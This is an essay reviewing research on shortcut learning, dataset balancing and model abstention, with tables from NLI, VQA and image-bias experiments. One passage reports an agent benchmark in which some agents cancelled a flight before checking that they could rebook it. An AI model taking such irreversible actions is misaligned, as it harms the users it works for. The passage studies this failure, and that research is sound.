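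They also want models to be able to abstain or ask the user for more information. Their example is the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise". A model that has to choose between two labels does no worse by guessing from such clues.

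This proposal seems to conflict with their defence of defaults, since a model that abstains whenever context is missing never uses its defaults. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer a way to reconcile the two. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

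$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a user who asks about "the president" means the current one. If the penalty for an error is 3 points, the model should answer, because the confidence threshold is 75%. If the penalty is 19 points, the threshold is 95%, and the model should ask which president the user means. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the penalty *L* is 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks use this kind of grading.

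One proposal is for each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. A test of this proposal used 4,326 factual questions, four leading models of late 2025, and a simple precaution in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer comparing scores would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the precaution improved the score at every penalty tested. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

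Models have since become better at declining factual questions they can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals, Artificial Analysis found that the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon did not get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and declined most of the others. But recognising a missing fact is different from recognising that a request is unclear.

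Models can identify some requests as unclear yet still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1, questions such as "Who was the president?" When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised most of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised accuracy but made clarifying questions even rarer, and these passages can supply an answer without settling what the user meant.

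Newer agents vary widely in how often they ask the user questions when a task is missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking would probably help. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, though it would do little for agents that violate constraints.

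An agent that abstains too late can do damage. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, and one that did not. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they could not rebook it. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while choosing at random whether to act or abstain would achieve at most 25%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. Several of these models now have stronger successors, but this weak relationship gives little reason to expect general progress alone to solve the problem.

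Training can make models better or worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason at length raised their accuracy but made them less likely to abstain, while a prompt describing when not to answer helped. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead used a simple classifier to detect signs of missing information in a model's internal activity. The classifier could trigger a clarifying question without retraining the model, and it worked almost as well as a trigger given labels showing which requests were incomplete.

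### Learning from few examples

The last proposal is to stop training on large labelled datasets wherever models already do about as well as people. Developers would give a pretrained model an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and focus on building large test sets. This would avoid exposing the model to most of the habits of hired writers.

Putting a few examples in the prompt has become the normal way to use a language model, but a small set of examples has correlations of its own. With eight examples, four for each label, a feature that appears in four of them lines up perfectly with the labels in 2 of the 70 possible arrangements. Among 100 such features unrelated to the task, about three would line up by chance. Examples in the prompt also made GPT-3 less sensitive to the premises in MNLI, even as its accuracy rose.

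Schwartz and Stanovsky expected some of these problems and warned that models would also pick up correlations in pretraining, as they did with dates and pronouns. The compression theory may explain why the approach can still succeed. With few examples, a learner that starts from nothing will choose the shortest rule, which is often a shortcut. But in Marty and colleagues' account, the length of a rule depends on the learner's prior knowledge. For a model that learned in pretraining what "sentiment" means, the correct rule may be the shorter one, especially if the prompt names it.

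## Experiments that balance, edit or filter the training data

Developers who do train on labelled examples can test these arguments by training a model on altered data and checking whether it still uses the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues did this on MNLI with one feature that has no bearing on inference (a pair of exclamation marks) and one that often does (word overlap).

### Punctuation and word overlap

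The researchers created a punctuation shortcut by editing hypotheses so that a quarter of them ended in "!!" and 90% of those were labeled neutral. They then discarded examples until the three labels were equally common among hypotheses with the marks and among those without. They balanced the labels in the same way among pairs where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, and among pairs where fewer than 20% do.

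They trained RoBERTa-large on one group at a time and tested it on both. For punctuation, the model did about equally well on both groups. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. It did especially poorly where the hypothesis followed from the premise.

Adding "!!" doesn't change an inference, but pairs with high and low overlap require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires only the knowledge that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing. Getting from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" to "He stays in a cold place" takes knowledge of the climate. A model trained only on the first kind of pair has no examples of the second to learn from, so its errors on the second don't prove that it kept the overlap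 rule. The test is also harsher than ordinary balancing, which leaves both kinds of pair in the training data.

The erasure experiment, in which removing information about overlap harmed the model far more than removing information about punctuation, also used models trained on balanced data. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect a feature in the model's internal representation, removed the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this hundreds of times. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds, when little information about overlap remained.

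The four balanced reviews made from "very", "not", "good" and "bad" show why a balanced feature can still be necessary. A model that could not distinguish "not" from "very" could get only half the reviews right, because "good" appears once in praise and once in criticism, and so does "bad".

For the same reason, finding a feature inside a model does not show that balancing has failed. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a classifier could recover each feature, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Balancing lowered the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for overlap almost unchanged (3.5 before, 3.6 after). The classifier still detected the exclamation marks 97.7% of the time after balancing. Two other methods, which give less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model, hardly changed the score for "!!" (42.9 and 48.5).

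Balancing can still help with features such as overlap and negation. Unusual combinations, such as a positive review that contains a negation, often involve difficult constructions like double negatives. Making these combinations as common as the others gives the model more practice with them. The benefit depends on having enough varied examples of the difficult constructions, and balancing by deletion adds no new ones.

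### Balancing men and women in photographs

Developers can balance only the features they have labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to name the objects in COCO photographs and the actions people perform in imSitu pictures. A second network, the attacker, then predicted from the first network's outputs whether a picture showed a man or a woman. It was given equal numbers of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

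They balanced the data by discarding pictures, first until no object or action appeared more than twice as often with one gender as with the other, and then until the numbers were equal or nearly equal. They also tried adversarial training, in which a critic network is trained to predict gender from the main network's internal features, while the main network is trained to do its task and make the critic's predictions fail. In the table, "gender guessed" is the attacker's accuracy, and average precision measures how well the main network did its task.

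| Training | COCO pictures | Gender guessed | Average precision | imSitu pictures | Gender guessed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 22,826 | 70.5% | 58.2 | 24,301 | 76.9% | 41.0 |
| At most 2 to 1 | 15,473 | 64.5% | 56.2 | 19,149 | 75.5% | 37.5 |
| Equal numbers | 6,156 | 63.2% | 48.2 | 14,684 | 74.8% | 34.6 |
| All pictures, adversarial | 22,826 | 64.9% | 56.4 | 24,301 | 62.7% | 38.9 |
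| Equal numbers, adversarial | 6,156 | 54.9% | 43.7 | 14,684 | 57.5% | 30.8 |

With equal numbers, an attacker guessing gender from the correct labels instead of the network's outputs was right only 53% to 54% of the time, down from about 68%. The outputs still helped the attacker guess gender, even though the labels had become almost useless for it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are responsible, such as children in pictures of cooking. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of women cooking, 100 of men cooking, and 100 of each doing other things. Children appear in 60 of the women's cooking pictures and 20 of the men's, but in only 15 of the women's other pictures and 5 of the men's. Gender is balanced, yet children appear four times as often with cooking as without it. A network that outputs "cooking" whenever it detects a child will do so for 75 pictures of women and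 25 of men.

The researchers also make a stronger claim, that training on balanced data amplifies bias as much as ordinary training does. Their evidence is the gap between what the network's outputs reveal and what labels with random errors would reveal. On COCO, the gap was 9.9 points with ordinary training and 10.4 with balanced training. On imSitu, it was 20.5 and 21.6. But the attacker received numerical scores from the network and only yes-or-no values from the labels. A network may give "handbag" a score of 20% for one picture and 2% for another without reporting a handbag in either, and the attacker can use that difference. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing scores with yes-or-no values.

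Mild balancing was a reasonable compromise on COCO. The 2-to-1 limit achieved most of the reduction and lowered average precision by two points, while full balancing discarded 73% of the pictures and lowered it by ten. Adversarial training gave almost the same result as the 2-to-1 limit, but the comparison is rough because balancing probably also changed the pictures used for the attacker. On imSitu, adversarial training was clearly better.

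None of these figures measures errors directly. When a network correctly labels a handbag, the label may reveal that the picture probably shows a woman, even if the network is no less accurate for women than for men.

### Cues in every part of the picture

The children in the kitchen are one of many such features. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict the recorded gender of people in COCO and OpenImages, another large image collection, after removing different parts of the pictures. They scored the classifiers by area under the curve (AUC), which is 50% for random guessing.

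| Information left in the COCO pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4% |
| The person's outline, filled in with white | 74.8% |
| Everything outside a box around the person | 70.8% |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 75.4% |
| The same list for ten kinds chosen at random | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% |

Average colour probably predicts gender because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while photographs of women are more often close-ups. Nobody could balance a dataset for every such feature, and covering up the people leaves most of these features in place. Meister and colleagues stress that a model trained for another task won't necessarily use a cue that is present in the data, and that using it isn't necessarily harmful.

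Meister and colleagues also examined a version of Wang and colleagues' adversarial method that blacks out parts of the picture before classification. They found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were background, and they conclude that such methods mostly remove information from the scene. However, a box around a person covered only 13% to 18% of the picture on average, so blacking out random pixels in a picture of one person would take more than 80% of them from the background. The method therefore seems to have removed people somewhat more than chance would, though it also removed about a fifth of the background, which may contain the objects that the network has to name. The results in the table above come from a different version, which changes internal features and leaves the picture intact.

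Meister and colleagues recommend accepting that the pictures differ, measuring accuracy separately for each group, and using training methods that take the groups into account.

### How weak a correlation can be

If developers can't balance every cue, they need to know whether models use the weak ones. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) added a coloured square to every training picture in nine two-way tasks, such as telling vehicles from food. At a bias of 60%, 60% of one class had a blue square and 40% a red one, with the proportions reversed for the other class. They trained small networks at eight levels of bias from 52% to 80%, with ten runs each.

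Performance rose with the bias when the test squares followed the training pattern, and fell when the same colours followed a different pattern. Both trends were roughly linear on a log-odds scale, and there was no level of bias below which the squares had no effect. The researchers conclude that weak correlations are the most problematic.

We would also expect a straight line from a classifier that gives the square its proper weight. At 52%, the square should multiply the odds of a class by 52/48, or about 1.08, which changes only answers that were almost tied. At 80%, it should multiply them by 4. A single weak correlation therefore does little damage, but several can add up. If ten independent clues at 60% all favour the same class, they multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58.

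The networks had still learned about the objects themselves. When the researchers removed the squares or gave them colours that had not appeared in training, performance hardly depended on the training bias, and the trend was only about a ninth as steep. Bissoto and colleagues found similar patterns in photographs of skin lesions, both with added squares and with real features such as rulers and ink marks.

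This result suggests that a developer may be able to repair a biased network by changing how much weight it gives to the features it already has, without teaching it new ones. Testing a model on data without the shortcut can also miss the problem, because a network that does well on pictures with no squares may still follow a blue square when there is one. However, the experiments tested biases only up to 80%, and networks may learn less about the object when the shortcut is nearly perfect.

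### Adding examples with different answers

Developers can also add examples, rather than discard them, so that the same cue appears with different answers. VQA 2.0 does this by adding a second image for each question. In a complete pair, the two images have different answers, so a rule that uses only the question is right at most once, and its accuracy on these pairs can't exceed 50%. Some answers can still be more common than others. If three "how many" questions have the answers 2 and 3, 2 and 1, and 2 and 4, always answering "2" is right half the time.

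When Elazar and colleagues swapped the images, they found that pairing had not made models fully attentive to them. Another test is VQA-CP v2, which redistributes the questions in VQA 2.0 so that each type of question has different common answers in training and testing. For questions beginning "What color is", the most common answer is "white" in training and "black" in the test. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) reports that an ordinary model scored 77.0% on held-out training questions and 57.7% on the test. This shows that the model learned the common answers when the data no longer offset them. It does not measure how much bias remains in VQA 2.0, because the redistribution created the difference between training and testing and may have separated many of the paired images.

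Elazar and colleagues automatically enlarged the MNLI training set by about two thirds. They paired the hypothesis from each entailment or contradiction example with a random premise and labelled the new pair neutral. After training on the enlarged set, the language model T5-large changed its answer 99.7% of the time when the premise was swapped, up from 71.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3%.

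The additions work because a model that ignores the premise can no longer beat the majority baseline. If the original data contain 100 different hypotheses for each label, the enlarged set has 100 pairs labelled entailment, 100 labelled contradiction and 300 labelled neutral. Each hypothesis that was not neutral now appears once with its old label and once as neutral, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can get only one of the two right. Its best possible score is 300 out of 500, or 60%, the same as always answering "neutral".

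But the additions may strengthen a different shortcut. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so the model also learns from the new examples that low overlap means "neutral", which is consistent with the rule HANS was built to expose. The model got its near-perfect score on swaps like those in the training data, and a test on HANS would show whether it had also become better at inference.

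The same idea worked less well in GPT-3's prompt. Adding swapped pairs to nine demonstrations raised attentiveness from 66.2% to 76.7% but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. A control prompt in which half the demonstrations were ordinary neutral examples reached 78.1% accuracy, so the larger share of neutral labels does not explain the drop in accuracy.

### Separating the simple patterns during training

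Other methods leave the data alone and change how the model learns from them. Clark and colleagues train a small model and a large one together, on the assumption that most shortcuts are simpler than the correct rule. The probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

$$p(y)\,s(y)\,g(y)$$

where *p*(*y*) is how common the answer is in training, *s*(*y*) comes from the small model and *g*(*y*) from the large one. Training rewards the pair for good joint answers and gives the small model an extra reward for good answers of its own, so it tends to take over the simple patterns. Developers then discard it and use only the large one.

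Suppose the wording of a question favours "2" over "3" by 3 to 1, while the picture favours "3" by 12 to 1. The correct odds in the training data are then 4 to 1 for "3". If the small model supplies the 3 to 1 from the wording, the large model has to learn the 12 to 1 from the picture, and it still gives those odds after the small model is removed.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and with one that works only when the shortcut is known, because it first trains a model on the shortcut alone. The researchers made two of the test sets by filtering. For MNLI, they deleted the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right. For animal pictures, they kept only the ones in which fewer than 5% of small patches were enough for a classifier to identify the animal.

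| Test | Ordinary training | Small and large model | Known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2, changed answers | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| VQA-CP v2, like the training data | 77.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| MNLI, filtered | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| MNLI, unfiltered | 84.3% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Animals, filtered | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Animals, unfiltered | 90.7% | 90.1% | 78.4% |

Methods given the shortcut did better on the changed or filtered tests but lost much more on the others. The small-model method gained ten points on VQA-CP v2 and only about two on the filtered sets, with small losses elsewhere. On HANS, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4%. Filtered examples may also be harder for other reasons.

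The method does not need a description of the shortcut, but Clark and colleagues chose its main setting using examples from the changed distributions. Developers who do not know how their data will change would not have such examples. The method also fails if the correct rule is simple, because the small model then learns it too. When the researchers made both models the same size, the method often did worse than ordinary training.

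### Five corrections compared

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compare balancing with other corrections when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. They trained image networks on nine versions of five datasets and then applied five corrections to each network. In eight versions, the training set had 800 pictures, and a feature such as a watermark or a person's gender matched the label in 98% of one or both classes, leaving only eight pictures in each group of exceptions. The ninth was a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of development but is not a valid way to determine it. Its smallest group had 93 training pictures.

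They divided each test set into four groups by label and shortcut, and averaged the accuracy of the four. The table gives this average for two of the versions, and its mean over all nine.

| Correction | Mean of nine | Tissue samples, one group of exceptions | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Retrain the last layer on equal groups | 68.8% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Give more weight to groups with high loss | 71.3% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
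| Remove the shortcut's direction from the internal features | 75.2% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Add generated pictures with the shortcut changed | 84.1% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Simple balancing, in the second row, had the lowest mean of the five corrections. The balanced set contained just 32 pictures, eight per group. Most networks had already memorised these and labelled them all correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to adjust. The method's developers recommend using pictures that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender gave every correction the same data and had no unseen pictures to spare.

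On the follicles, balancing nearly matched the best method. The balanced set had 372 pictures, and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right, so there were errors to learn from. But the number of exceptions was not the only difference. The follicles' shortcut was also weaker, matching the label in roughly 80% of each class. And on one version of the tissue samples, balancing came first with only eight pictures per group, though by 0.3 points.

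The most successful method also changes the data. It alters each picture until the network's answer changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the network was probably following a shortcut, and the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. It then retrains only the last layer, as simple balancing does, so its advantage over simple balancing comes from having many more exceptions to the shortcut to learn from.

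The comparison favours this method in one respect, because its teacher was a network trained on data without the correlation, which supplied knowledge that the other methods did not receive. In practice, an expert would have to take the teacher's place and judge four altered pictures for each of the 1,000 training and validation pictures, or about 4,000 in total. Bender also helped to develop the method. The method made no difference on one version of the tissue samples, and the researchers could not find out why.

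The other four methods need to know which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these pictures automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced the network, but they got usable groups for only five of the nine versions. In photographs where the shortcut for blond hair was the person's gender, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. Using automatic groups lowered the result of balancing on the follicles from 82.7% to 76.1%.

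Rare exceptions also make it hard to choose between corrected models. The validation sets had two pictures in each group of exceptions, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Methods with many settings suffered most, because a search through hundreds of versions can find one that gets both pictures right by luck. Balancing has few settings and takes little computing time.

### What a balanced dataset costs

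The number of usable examples falls quickly as a shortcut becomes more reliable. Suppose a shortcut with two values matches the label in a share *b* of each of two equally large classes. Balancing by deletion keeps all the exceptions and an equal number of the other examples, so the share of the data that remains is

$$2(1-b)$$

Balancing leaves 80% of the data at a bias of 60%, 40% at a bias of 80%, and 4% at a bias of 98%, which is how 800 pictures became 32. Balancing several independent shortcuts in every combination multiplies these shares, so five shortcuts with a bias of 80% each would leave 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1% of the data. Balancing every combination of features would leave nothing to learn, as in the XOR example.

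Reweighting keeps all the examples, but when 98% of them follow the correlation, each exception has to count 49 times as much as an ordinary example. A large network can memorise eight heavily weighted pictures without changing how it treats new ones.

Balancing therefore compares best with other methods when developers know the shortcut, nothing in the task justifies using it, and there are enough exceptions to represent the variety in each group. Training on random backgrounds met these conditions by creating exceptions in software, and it nearly closed the background gap. Equalising disease rates between hospitals was less successful, partly because it discarded many scans.

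If the shortcut is known, deliberately collecting exceptions to it is much more efficient than collecting more data of the same kind. If a set of 800 pictures has eight exceptions in each class, adding 92 more exceptions per class would enlarge the balanced set from 32 pictures to 400. Adding 184 pictures collected the same way as the original 800 would add about four exceptions and enlarge the balanced set to about 40.
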